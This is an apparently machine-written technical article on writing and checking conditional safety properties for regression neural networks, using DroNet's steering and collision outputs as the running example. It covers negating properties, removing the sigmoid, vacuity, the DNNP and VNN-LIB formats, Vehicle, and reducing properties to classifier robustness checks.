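# Conditional safety properties for regression neural networks: limiting a steering angle by a predicted collision probability

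## What does it mean to limit one network output by another?

A conditional output property requires a neural network to keep a chosen output within a stated limit whenever a stated condition holds. Such requirements suit networks that control machines, because a command that is harmless in one situation can be dangerous in another. Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) built one such network, DroNet, to fly a small drone along city streets. It takes a greyscale camera image of 200 by 200 pixels and returns a steering angle and a probability that the drone is about to hit something.

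In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer proposed a rule that allows this network only gentle turns when it predicts a low chance of collision. For every possible image, if the collision probability is at most 0.1, the steering angle must be between −5 and +5 degrees. The condition (the probability) and the limit (the angle range) both concern numbers that the network itself computes, so a checker doesn't need to know whether an obstacle was really there. This makes the rule easy to state but restricts what it can mean for safety.

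### Why a continuous output needs a chosen limit

Most work on checking neural networks developed around classifiers. A classifier is usually defined as a network that computes a score for each class and labels the input with the highest-scoring class, as in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). All inputs with the same label form a decision region, and decision boundaries separate these regions. An obvious requirement for a classifier is robustness, which means that a small change to the input must not change the class. For example, a stop sign with a little noise added should still be classified as a stop sign. Someone has to decide how much noise counts as a little, but there is no need to set a limit on how far the output may move, because the class either changes or stays the same.

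A regression network outputs one or more continuous numbers, so the requirement that "the class must not change" has no direct counterpart. If one pixel gets slightly brighter, a steering angle of 3.10 degrees may become 3.11. Practically every network that responds to its input would fail a requirement that the output never change, so someone must choose a tolerance. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, write the requirement as |g(z + δ) − g(z)| ≤ ε. Here z is the original input, δ is a disturbance of bounded size, g is the predictor (in their case a network averaged over random noise) and ε is the largest shift the user will accept. They also observe that researchers have explored the robustness of regression models less than that of classifiers.

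DroNet shows the contrast within a single network, since its developers treated steering as regression and collision as a yes-or-no classification. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) generated twenty properties for DroNet, each covering all images in which no pixel differed from a test image by more than 2. Ten required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the original angle. The other ten required the collision class to match a target class, which needed no tolerance. The 10-degree limit was a judgement. For a car-steering network in the same study, the team narrowed an earlier range of ±30 degrees to ±10 because that seemed more realistic for driving.

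The rule about gentle turns differs from all twenty in two ways. It requires the angle to lie near straight ahead, whatever the angle was for a neighbouring picture, so it has no reference image. It also uses the collision output as a number between 0 and 1, without rounding it to "collision" or "no collision". Under such a rule, DroNet is a regression network with two outputs.

### Input boxes, counterexamples, verifiers and falsifiers

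A property also needs a set of inputs over which it should hold. The usual choice is an input box, in which each coordinate ranges independently over an interval. DroNet's images have 40,000 pixels, and if every pixel ranges from 0 to 1, the box contains every greyscale picture of that size. Very few of these are street scenes, and far more look like television static. A global property covers the network's whole input domain, while a local property covers only a small region around a known input, as in the twenty properties just described. When Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer surveyed the benchmarks then in use, they found only four global properties with limits on output values, apart from the ones they added themselves. All four were for a network that reads handwritten digits.

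A counterexample to a conditional output property is an input for which the condition holds but the output violates the limit. An image with a predicted collision probability of 0.05 and a steering angle of 12 degrees is a counterexample to the DroNet rule. An image with a probability of 0.6 and an angle of 40 degrees is not, even though the angle is larger, because the condition fails and so the rule does not limit the angle.

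A verifier tries to prove that the region contains no counterexamples. A falsifier searches for one, but failing to find one proves nothing, since a counterexample may exist where it did not look. In the annual competition for verifiers, each specification describes what a counterexample would look like, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description, and refutes it by producing an input that does. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time or returning "unknown" earns none.

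When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. They run the network on the input that tool supplies and check whether the output violates the property. This works because a single run is enough to check a counterexample, whereas there is no comparably quick test for a claim that a box of images contains none.

### A condition on an output is a condition on inputs

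At first sight the DroNet rule seems to relate two outputs and to leave the inputs alone. But the network computes both outputs from the same image, so the phrase "the collision probability is at most 0.1" picks out a set of images, namely those that the network maps to a probability of 0.1 or less. If p(x) is the probability for image x and s(x) is the steering angle, the rule covers the set

S = { x in the box : p(x) ≤ 0.1 }

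and demands that s(x) lie between −5 and +5 degrees for every x in S.

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, so the input box is a square. Its collision probability is a − b, or zero where that difference is negative, and its steering angle is 20b degrees. The condition, a probability of at most 0.1, holds where a ≤ b + 0.1, which is the part of the square on one side of a slanted line, about 60% of its area. The limit, an angle of at most 5 degrees, holds only where b ≤ 0.25. The input a = 0.5, b = 0.5 is therefore a counterexample, because its probability is 0 and its angle is 10 degrees.

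Suppose that further training changes the first formula to a − b/2. The wording of the rule stays the same, but the region it selects shrinks to 35% of the square. The set S depends on the network's weights as well as the rule, so retraining can change it.

For DroNet, S lies in a space of 40,000 dimensions, and several layers of computation determine its shape. It need not be a box, it may consist of many separate pieces, and no engineer could write it down by hand. It could also be empty, in which case the property would hold trivially. The same is true for a band property, whose condition is that the predicted probability lies in a given interval, such as 0.1 to 0.2. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer wrote ten properties of this form for DroNet, and falsifiers found counterexamples to all ten.

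### How DroNet produces and uses its two numbers

DroNet is small, with about 320,000 adjustable parameters. An image first passes through shared convolutional layers, which include three residual blocks, groups of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The network then splits into two final layers, one for steering and one for collision. Both outputs are computed from the same internal features with different weights, and nothing in the architecture constrains one output by the value of the other.

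Loquercio and colleagues trained the steering output with squared error and the collision output with cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. Adding the two losses unweighted gave very poor results, because the steering error produced much larger corrections early in training. They therefore multiplied the collision loss by a weight that stays at zero for the first ten passes through the data and then rises towards one. They describe the collision output as an index of the network's uncertainty and call it a probability for convenience, cautioning that it is not strictly one in the Bayesian sense. The 0.1 in the rule should therefore not be read as a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

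The flight controller turns each number into a command. At frame k, with collision probability p and raw steering output s between −1 and 1, it computes a forward speed v and a yaw angle θ (the rotation of the drone about its vertical axis):

v(k) = 0.3 · v(k−1) + 0.7 · (1 − p) · Vmax

θ(k) = 0.5 · θ(k−1) + 0.5 · 90° · s

The first term in each line smooths the motion by carrying over part of the previous command. If p stays at 0.1, the speed settles at 90% of the maximum. This suggests reading the rule as a ban on commanding a sharp turn while commanding nearly full speed. On the controller's scale, the limit of 5 degrees corresponds to a raw output of about 0.056. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single bad frame, since after straight flight one output of s = 1 yields a yaw of 45 degrees instead of 90, but a run of bad frames has almost its full effect.

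Neither formula contains both p and s, so the controller does not prevent a fast, sharp turn if the network's outputs produce one. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026; first published in a journal in 2021) describes a later version for a palm-sized drone with the same limitation. Its controller multiplies the target speed by the square of (1 − p) and adds a running total to p, so that repeated warnings keep the drone slow, but it filters the steering separately. *A Sim-to-Real Deep Learning-based Framework for Autonomous Nano-drone Racing* (2023) describes a controller that combines the two outputs. The drone follows the steering output when the collision probability is below 0.7, with no cap on the angle based on that probability, and otherwise rotates by 180 degrees.

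### No training image carried both labels

The training data give little reason to expect that the network learned to make its outputs agree, because the steering and collision examples came from different recordings. Loquercio and colleagues took the steering examples from a public collection of car recordings made for the Udacity self-driving project, using images from the forward-facing camera and the steering angle logged with each one. Those recordings contain no collision data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Powered Drone Mimics Cars and Bikes to Navigate Through City Streets*. So the team mounted a camera on the handlebars of a bicycle and rode towards vehicles, pedestrians and other obstacles, starting each recording far away and stopping very close. They collected about 32,000 images in 137 sequences and labelled them by hand, marking distant frames 0 and near frames 1.

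The original paper thus describes one source of images for each output, and no image with both labels. Niculescu and colleagues explicitly call the two sets disjoint, listing about 39,100 car images labelled only with steering and 32,200 bicycle images labelled only with collision.

During training, each image corrected only one of the two outputs. No example showed what the steering angle should be at a given collision probability, and no term in the loss penalised a bad combination of the two. Any agreement between the outputs must therefore come indirectly, through the shared layers and similarities between the two sets of images. Niculescu and colleagues attribute the weak convergence they saw when training their own version to the disjoint image sets, and suspect that sharing nearly all the layers between two very different tasks may have made it worse.

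Flight tests support this. Lamberti, Bellone and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs*, flew that version through a corridor 2 metres wide, with obstacles 1 metre wide against alternate walls. It failed at the first pair of obstacles in all fifteen runs. The collision probability stayed high while the steering output kept the drone in the middle of the lane, so the drone either hovered or drifted into the first obstacle. Two new networks, trained on 66,000 images that each had both labels, flew the same course, and each got past the first pair of obstacles in all fifteen of its runs.

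This is good evidence that the two outputs can be inconsistent, but weaker evidence about the cause. Lamberti and colleagues designed the course to expose the older network's weakness, and their new images also came from the drone's own camera while a human piloted it. They saw a high collision probability with too little steering, whereas the DroNet rule concerns a low probability with too much steering.

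The missing joint labels also raise doubt about the rule itself. On an empty road with a sharp bend, the collision probability should be low and the steering angle should be large. Loquercio and colleagues tested DroNet on such bends, including a 160-degree curve. A 5-degree cap may well forbid correct flying there, and DroNet's data cannot show how often, because no image is labelled with both quantities. The *PULP-Dronet v3 dataset* (2024), the public release of the newer images, includes the pilot's turning command for each image and whether an obstacle stood within 2 metres. An engineer could use such data to at least count how often a competent pilot turns hard with nothing in the way, and set the limit accordingly.

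### Where the condition can come from

In the DroNet rule, whether the condition holds depends on another of the network's outputs, but in other rules it may depend on the raw inputs or on a fact about the scene.

The simplest conditions are on raw inputs. The best-known benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding each other. Each network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The condition "the other aircraft is far away and slow" is an input box, a set of intervals on those inputs, so anyone can write it down without looking at the network.

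When a rule's condition is on another output, the network's own prediction determines whether the rule applies. If DroNet wrongly assigns a collision probability of 0.05 to an image of a wall, the condition holds and the cap on steering applies. If it wrongly assigns 0.6 to an empty street, the rule does not apply.

A condition on the scene might be "if the road bends to the left, the network must not steer hard to the right". Whether such a condition holds depends on the world, and people often think about safe driving in this form. But a verifier cannot check this requirement directly, because a bend in the road is neither an interval on any pixel nor one of DroNet's outputs. One remedy is to train a second, small network, called a characterizer, to detect whether the image shows a bend. The condition then becomes an output condition on the characterizer, so any mistakes the characterizer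 makes carry over to the condition.

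## How is such a requirement written as a formal property?

In symbols, a conditional output property has the form

for every x in B: C(N(x)) → L(N(x))

Here B is the input box, N(x) is the list of numbers the network computes from input x, C is the condition and L is the limit. The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is false only when C holds and L fails.

Software for checking networks often splits a property into a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, the general form that Shriver and colleagues give. A predicted collision probability is an output, so the condition C of a band property has to go into the postcondition, which becomes "either C fails or L holds". This has the same counterexamples as "if C, then L". But a tool that accepts preconditions may not accept a condition on an output, since "precondition" usually refers only to inputs.

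The form also suits networks that have nothing to do with steering. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, wrote properties for a network that sorts pictures of clothing. One of them applies whenever "sneaker" has the highest score, and requires the sneaker score to be closer to the sandal score than to the shirt score:

|sneaker − shirt| > |sneaker − sandal|

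The condition that the sneaker score is the highest means neither difference can be negative, so the absolute-value signs can be removed and the limit simplifies to sandal > shirt. Toledo and colleagues also wrote properties of this kind without the condition, which are harder to satisfy because the limit then applies to every picture in the box.

### The ten DroNet properties

For DroNet, Shriver and colleagues divided the range of collision probabilities into ten bands and gave each band its own steering limit. Every property covers the whole input box. In the table, p is the predicted collision probability and z is the number DroNet computes just before its final sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

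| Condition on p | Same condition on z | Permitted steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < p ≤ 0.1 | z ≤ −2.197 | −5° to +5° |
| 0.1 < p ≤ 0.2 | −2.197 < z ≤ −1.386 | −10° to +10° |
| 0.2 < p ≤ 0.3 | −1.386 < z ≤ −0.847 | −20° to +20° |
| 0.3 < p ≤ 0.4 | −0.847 < z ≤ −0.405 | −30° to +30° |
| 0.4 < p ≤ 0.5 | −0.405 < z ≤ 0 | −40° to +40° |
| 0.5 < p ≤ 0.6 | 0 < z ≤ 0.405 | −50° to +50° |
| 0.6 < p ≤ 0.7 | 0.405 < z ≤ 0.847 | −60° to +60° |
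| 0.7 < p ≤ 0.8 | 0.847 < z ≤ 1.386 | −70° to +70° |
| 0.8 < p ≤ 0.9 | 1.386 < z ≤ 2.197 | −80° to +80° |
| 0.9 < p ≤ 1.0 | z > 2.197 | −90° to +90° |

The bands meet without overlapping, so each probability above 0 falls under exactly one limit. Together the ten properties form a single rule whose limit rises in steps. Checking them separately shows which band a failure occurs in.

### Negating the implication

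Solvers look for an example of something, so the property has to become a description of its own counterexamples. For the band from 0.1 to 0.2, with s for the steering angle in degrees, the starting point is

for every x in B: (0.1 < p ≤ 0.2) → (−10 ≤ s ≤ 10)

A "for every" statement is false when at least one x breaks it, so its negation begins with "there is". An implication is false when its first part holds and its second part fails, which gives

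there is an x in B: (0.1 < p ≤ 0.2) and not (−10 ≤ s ≤ 10)

The limit is really two inequalities joined by "and", and it fails as soon as one of them does:

there is an x in B: (0.1 < p ≤ 0.2) and (s < −10 or s > 10)

Finally, the "or" can move to the outside, which leaves two separate searches:

- an x in B with 0.1 < p ≤ 0.2 and s > 10
- an x in B with 0.1 < p ≤ 0.2 and s < −10

Each search involves only inequalities joined by "and", a form that most solvers handle well. The property holds exactly when neither search has a solution. *Property Reduction*, a page in the manual for DNNV, a program that translates properties for different verifiers, shows the lowest DroNet band reduced to two problems in the same way. The ten bands therefore produce twenty searches.

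The negation keeps the condition and reverses only the limit. If an engineer forgets to reverse the limit, the solver will search for an image in the band with a gentle turn. It will probably find one at once and return "sat" (satisfiable), which is easy to mistake for a violation. When the negation is correct, "sat" means that the property is false and "unsat" means that it is true.

### Removing the sigmoid

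DroNet's collision output is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This function is strictly increasing: a larger z always gives a larger p. Comparing p with a fixed threshold c is therefore the same as comparing z with the value that the sigmoid maps to c, and solving the equation for z gives

p ≤ c exactly when z ≤ ln(c / (1 − c))

The right-hand side is ln(1/9), about −2.197, for c = 0.1 and ln(1/4), about −1.386, for c = 0.2. The collision probability is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2 exactly when z is between these two values. If we remove the final sigmoid from the network and bound z instead, the property still selects the same images.

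The conversion is useful because many verifiers handle only networks whose activation functions are made of straight-line pieces, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Of the three verifiers that Toledo and colleagues used, only one accepted other activation functions. For one experiment, they replaced the sigmoid at the end of a different network, an image generator, with a straight-line approximation that climbs from 0 at z = −2 to 1 at z = 2. This was reasonable for pixel brightness, but it would distort a band property. Under the approximation, the band from 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to z between −1.6 and −1.2, where the true sigmoid gives probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.23. A tool would therefore miss most of the intended band, from 0.1 to about 0.17, and would also search images above it, from 0.2 to about 0.23.

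The exact version works because the sigmoid is the last operation before the output and the property compares its result only with constants. The thresholds are irrational, so any decimal in a file is slightly off. For a proof, it is safest to round outwards and search between −2.1973 and −1.3862. If that wider band contains no violation, neither does the original. A violation found in the added margin may not be genuine, but running the original network once on that input will show whether the predicted probability lies in the original band.

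### End bands, strict inequalities and units

The two end bands need only one threshold each. No probability exceeds 1, so the top band is z > 2.197. The lowest band is 0 < p ≤ 0.1 in the full list, but Shriver and colleagues use p ≤ 0.1 in their worked example. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic because a sigmoid never reaches 0. On a computer, however, the sigmoid of a very negative z can round to 0, and the first version would then exempt the images with the lowest predicted risk. Writing the condition as z ≤ −2.197, with no lower bound, avoids this.

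Negating s ≤ 10 gives s > 10, a strict inequality, but many tools accept only ≤ and ≥. Shriver and colleagues replace "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. They point out that this works for floating-point numbers, the finite set of values that computers use, but not for real numbers, which have no largest value below b.

A cruder method is to have the solver search for s ≥ 10 instead. If it finds nothing, the original property holds. If it returns an image with an angle of exactly 10 degrees, that image is not a counterexample. Including the lower edge of each band is harmless when all ten properties are checked. An image with p exactly 0.1 then falls under both the 5-degree and the 10-degree limits, but the stricter 5-degree limit already applied to it.

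Mistakes with units are far more serious. On the flight controller's scale, where a raw output of 1 means 90 degrees, a limit of 10 degrees is 10/90, or about 0.111. An engineer who types 10 into the file sets a limit of 900 degrees. The network will probably never exceed that, so a proof of the property would not show that it respects the intended limit.

Input bounds also have to be on the scale the network uses. The *Examples* page of DNNV's manual includes a property for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. Inputs to those networks are normalized by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored range, so the property file has to convert the distances to about −0.304 and −0.299.

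The controller's scale does not keep the raw output between −1 and 1 for every image in the box either. Falsifiers found counterexamples in the top band too, with angles beyond 90 degrees.

### Steps or a slope

The permitted angle jumps at every band edge. For example, an image with an angle of 15 degrees is a counterexample if p = 0.200 but not if p = 0.201, although nothing about flying a drone changes between those two values.

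A limit that rises linearly with p would remove the jumps. Above p = 0.1, each limit in the table is 100 times the lower edge of its band, which suggests the rule |s| ≤ 100 × p. This rule nearly matches the table just above each of these edges and is looser across the rest of the band. At p = 0.2, for example, it permits 20 degrees and the table permits 10. Below p = 0.05 it is stricter than the table, and unreasonably so, since at p = 0.01 it would allow a turn of only 1 degree. Setting the limit to 5 degrees or 100 × p, whichever is larger, fixes this. Any network that satisfies all ten band properties also satisfies the corrected rule.

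The negation of the slope takes only two searches to cover the whole range of probabilities, s > 100p and s < −100p, instead of twenty. (The repaired version adds |s| > 5 to both.) However, the sigmoid has to stay. In terms of z the rule is |s| ≤ 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that no choice of thresholds can turn back into straight lines. Narrower steps could approximate the slope, but a hundred bands with jumps of 1 degree would need two hundred searches. The staircase is therefore the practical choice for a verifier that cannot handle a sigmoid, while the slope is probably better for a falsifier, which only has to run the network and follow its gradients.

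### Where the numbers came from

The limits on the steering angle came from intuition. Toledo and colleagues explain that the limits widen as the predicted collision probability rises because a drone should not turn sharply when a collision is unlikely. This idea is sensible, but it does not determine any of the ten numbers.

DroNet's controller gives one way to examine these limits. At a steady collision probability p, the drone flies at a fraction (1 − p) of its top speed. Speed multiplied by steering angle is a rough measure of how violent a turn is. With top speed counted as 1, the lowest band allows at most 5 on this measure, the band just above 0.5 allows 25, and the top band allows 9. If the rule is meant to prevent fast, sharp turns, it is loosest in the middle of the range. A limit that kept the measure at 5 throughout would be 5 / (1 − p) degrees, which is 10 degrees at p = 0.5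 and 50 degrees at p = 0.9. The drone may need the extra freedom in the middle to swerve around obstacles, but then the limit should be based on how far it needs to swerve.

The properties also constrain the network's output for one image at a time, whereas the controller mixes each output with the previous command. Suppose a drone has been flying with p = 0.85 and turning at 80 degrees, and the next image gives p = 0.05 and 5 degrees. The table permits both pairs of values. The controller's formulas then give a new command of a 42.5-degree turn at about 71% of top speed. Neither image is a counterexample, but the new command is the kind that the rule was supposed to prevent.

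The formula includes the predicted collision probability p and the steering angle s but not the shape of the road, so choosing better thresholds would not solve the problem of the sharp bend on an empty road. Some counterexamples may therefore show correct flying, and a person has to look at the image to recognise them. Raising the steering limit enough to allow such bends would defeat most of the rule's purpose.

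### Properties that hold because nothing reaches the band

If the network never predicts a collision probability between 0.1 and 0.2 for an image in the box, the property for that band is vacuously true, meaning it holds whatever steering angles the network outputs. A network that always predicted 0.95 would satisfy nine of the ten DroNet properties this way, and a verifier would report all nine as proved.

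Vacuity can be tested by removing the steering limit from the negated property and running the search again. The solver then looks for any x in B with 0.1 < p ≤ 0.2. If it finds one, the property is not vacuous. If it proves that none exists, the property holds whatever steering angle the network outputs, so the earlier proof does not show that the network limits steering.

Checking that a band contains at least one image often doesn't require a solver. One could run the network on a few thousand recorded images and see whether any falls in the band. Even two images may be enough, one with p below 0.1 and another with p above 0.9. Every blend of the two lies in the input box, and because DroNet computes a continuous function, p passes through every value in between as the first image fades into the second. None of the ten bands can therefore be empty, and repeatedly halving the interval between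 the two images finds an image in any chosen band in a dozen or so runs of the network.

For DroNet, every band is known to contain inputs that meet the condition, because falsifiers found a counterexample in each band and a counterexample has to meet the condition. But a camera would not record a blend of an empty street and a wall, and a band can be full of blends and static and contain hardly any street scenes. Running the network on recorded images will reveal this, but the test with the limit deleted will not.

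Vacuity is a greater risk for local properties. In a small box around one photograph, p might range only from 0.62 to 0.71, so eight of the ten properties would hold simply because no input in the box meets their conditions. A property can also hold trivially because the network can never exceed its limit. If DroNet had a final layer that kept the steering angle within 90 degrees, the top band's property would be true for every image, whatever its probability. To detect this, one can delete the condition instead of the limit and search for any angle beyond the limit.

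### Writing the property in DNNP

A tool needs the formula in a file. For a long time each verifier had its own format, and some had none. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, report that two well-known verifiers had their properties built into the program, so for one of them a new property could mean writing code and recompiling it. DNNV accepts a single property language, DNNP, and translates it for thirteen verifiers. DNNP is embedded in the programming language Python. In it, the band from 0.1 to 0.2 looks roughly like this:

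```
from dnnv.properties import *

N = Network("N")
limit = 10 / 90    # 10 degrees on the controller's scale

Forall(
    x,
    Implies(
        And(0 <= x <= 1, 0.1 < N(x)[0, 1] <= 0.2),
        -limit <= N(x)[0, 0] <= limit,
    ),
)
```

The file assumes that the network returns one row of numbers, with steering first and collision second. It follows the original formula closely, with "for all" and "implies" written out, and DNNV negates it. The line `0 <= x <= 1` applies to all 40,000 pixels. DNNP also lets users supply values when they start the program, so one file could serve all ten properties if the two band edges and the limit were left open.

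### Writing it in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the format that verifiers read in their annual competition. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so whoever writes it (a person or a translating program) has to negate the property first. In version 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
; ... and so on up to X_39999
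(assert (>= Y_1 0.1))
(assert (<= Y_1 0.2))
(assert (or (<= Y_0 -0.1111) (>= Y_0 0.1111)))
```

The operator comes before the two values it compares, so the first line means that X_0 is at least 0. The pixels alone require 80,000 inequalities, two per pixel. The value 0.1111 is 10/90 rounded down, which makes the search region slightly larger than the exact one, so a proof that covers it also covers the exact region. For a network without its sigmoid, −2.1973 and −1.3862 would replace 0.1 and 0.2.

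*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in this format. It has no exact grammar, and solvers now accept incompatible variants of it. It assumes one network with one input and one output (a single block of numbers). It cannot specify which kind of numbers the solver should reason about. It also has no formal semantics to define precisely the mathematical question that a file expresses, so nobody can prove that a solver answers the right question.

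Version 2.0, which they published in May 2026, starts with a declaration of the network. After a line that gives the version number, the same band property becomes:

```
(declare-network dronet
  (declare-input image float32 [1,200,200,1])
  (declare-output steering float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output collision float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= image[0,0,0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= image[0,0,0,0] 1.0))
; ... and so on for the other 39,999 pixels
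(assert (> collision[0,0] 0.1))
(assert (<= collision[0,0] 0.2))
(assert (or (< steering[0,0] -0.1111) (> steering[0,0] 0.1111)))
```

DroNet's two outputs now have separate names, so steering and collision are harder to confuse. The solver matches these names to the network file's outputs by order, so listing them in the wrong order would still swap them. The language has "and", "or", comparisons and arithmetic, but not "implies" or "for all". The property still has to be negated before it goes into the file, and each pixel needs its own bounds.

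A property file can also name a value inside the network. For DroNet, this could be z, the number just before the sigmoid. The condition could then use the thresholds −2.197 and −1.386 without changing the network file. Version 1.0 would require removing the sigmoid and checking the shortened copy. Roy and colleagues object to a similar workaround, merging several networks into one file before checking them, because the checked file is then not the deployed one.

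Version 2.0 allows several networks in one file, so such merging is no longer needed. A condition could refer to a second network that takes the same image as input, although the user would have to specify in the file that the two inputs are equal, pixel by pixel. The user can also declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure with different weights, which allows a solver to reuse its work on one for the other.

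The word `float32` specifies 32-bit floating-point numbers, on which networks commonly run. Many solvers calculate as if networks used exact real numbers, so rounding errors can make a proof wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues chose not to exclude these solvers. A user can write `real` in place of `float32` to let the solver use exact real numbers, accepting that the result may not hold for the running network. The choice also affects the edges of a band, because replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one at the next representable number is exact for `float32` but not for `real`.

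The formal semantics defines a VNN-LIB file as a yes-or-no question: is there an input for which every assertion is true? This question is precise only if the function that the network file computes is also defined. Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, which has no formal semantics and changes from year to year. Roy and colleagues therefore list the few things a network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They wrote the whole definition in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure it is consistent. They also announced that the 2026 verifier competition would include benchmarks in the new format.

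### Vehicle and limits that come from a proof

Properties written in DNNP or VNN-LIB do not extend beyond the network's outputs. Vehicle is a language that connects a property of a network to a proof about the machine the network controls. A user writes the requirement once, in a readable form, and Vehicle turns it into queries for a verifier. If the verifier succeeds, Vehicle passes the result to a proof checker, which can use it as a step in a larger proof.

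Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, demonstrated this on a simulated car in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network with over 20,000 nodes receives the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. The property is

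if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The limit has two sides, so Vehicle produced two negated searches, as for a DroNet band. These searches are harder in one respect, because the limit involves both inputs and an output. Daggitt and colleagues note that verifiers which only map regions of inputs to regions of outputs cannot handle such a limit, and they used Marabou instead. A band property avoids this difficulty because its condition and limit involve only outputs.

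The 2022 version of Vehicle worked with one verifier, Marabou, and one proof checker, Agda. Development has continued, and Roy and colleagues, who include Daggitt, cite a 2025 paper on Vehicle as an example of the higher-level tools that a common format like VNN-LIB should support. An engineer would therefore write the requirement in Vehicle, while VNN-LIB is a format for passing searches to solvers.

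In the car example, the limit of 1.25 follows from the width of the road. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre, and the next change in the wind can use up 1 of them. The expression 2x − y counts the current sensor error twice and the previous one once, so errors can account for another 0.75. That leaves 1.25 for the network. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the car never leaves the road if the network respects this limit at every step. There is no such argument for DroNet's 10-degree limit, and constructing one would require a model of how the drone moves and how close it may come to an obstacle.

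## How is the property converted into a form that existing tools accept?

An adversarial attack searches for an altered input that changes a classifier's answer. Attacks run quickly even on large networks, but they look only for changes of class. A band property involves no classes, so an attack cannot work on it directly. Many verifiers had a similar restriction. When Shriver and colleagues presented DNNV, they named MIPVerify as one that could not take more general properties as written.

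Shriver and colleagues got round this by changing the network instead of the attack. Their method, which they call property reduction, builds a classifier around the regression network. The classifier has two output scores, and the requirement on it always has the same form:

for every x in [0, 1]ⁿ: score 0 > score 1

The network must therefore classify every input as class 0. This is a robustness property, which many attacks and verifiers support. Its input region is very large but has a familiar shape, because the images with every pixel between 0 and 1 are exactly those in which no pixel differs from mid-grey by more than 0.5. An attack designed to search near one image can therefore search the whole region if it starts from mid-grey and uses a radius of 0.5.

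### From the formula to a list of inequalities

Negating the property produces searches called disjuncts, and the reduction builds one new network for each. The band from 0.1 to 0.2 has two disjuncts, one for steering above 10 degrees and one for steering below −10 degrees.

The disjunct "steering above 10" requires p > 0.1, p ≤ 0.2 and s > 10, with s in degrees. The reduction rewrites each inequality with "≤" in the middle, the variables on the left and a constant on the right:

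- −p ≤ −0.1
- p ≤ 0.2
- −s ≤ −10

Two of these inequalities were strict, so their constants must be lowered to the next number the computer can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, −10 becomes about −10.000001. The calculations below omit these tiny changes.

The list now fits the standard form Ay ≤ b, where y = (p, s) is the pair of outputs. Each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one inequality, and b holds the constants:

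```
A = [ -1   0 ]      b = [ -0.1 ]
    [  1   0 ]          [  0.2 ]
    [  0  -1 ]          [ -10  ]
```

The points that satisfy such a list form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Here the polytope is a strip 0.1 wide that starts at 10 degrees and has no upper limit.

### The prefix and the suffix

A prefix layer in front of the original network maps the unit cube onto the input box. For a coordinate that ranges from l to u, it computes l + (u − l)·x. DroNet's pixels already range from 0 to 1, so its prefix changes nothing. For the aircraft distance in ACAS Xu, which ran from about −0.304 to −0.299 after normalization, the prefix would multiply x by 0.005 and subtract 0.304. This helps a search because a step of 0.01 then covers 1% of the permitted range in every coordinate.

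The reduction also copies the network's inputs alongside its outputs, so that an inequality can involve both. The crosswind property from Vehicle, which limits a combination of sensor readings and the network's output, then becomes an ordinary row of A. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for an aircraft-taxiing controller that uses the same technique. The benchmark's proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output because the older VNN-LIB format could not express their limit.

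Behind the network comes a suffix of two layers. The first has one neuron per inequality and computes ReLU(Ay − b), which is the amount by which each inequality fails, or zero if it holds. The second layer adds these amounts to give score 0, while score 1 is always 0. For "steering above 10", score 0 is

V = ReLU(0.1 − p) + ReLU(p − 0.2) + ReLU(10 − s)

Five pairs of outputs show how this works:

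| p | s | ReLU(0.1 − p) | ReLU(p − 0.2) | ReLU(10 − s) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 12° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12° | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 4° | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 4° | 0.05 | 0 | 6 | 6.05 |
| 0.15 | −12° | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

Only the top row is a counterexample for this disjunct. The pair (0.25, 12°) is outside the band by 0.05, and (0.15, 4°) is 6 degrees short of a violation. The bottom row violates the band property because its steering angle is too far in the other direction. The network for the other disjunct, whose last term is ReLU(s + 10), gives that pair a score of 0.

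### Why the two problems are equivalent

A proof that follows the steps of the construction shows that the reduction neither loses counterexamples nor adds false ones. The property fails exactly when some input satisfies at least one disjunct, and the rows of Ay ≤ b are the inequalities of that disjunct.

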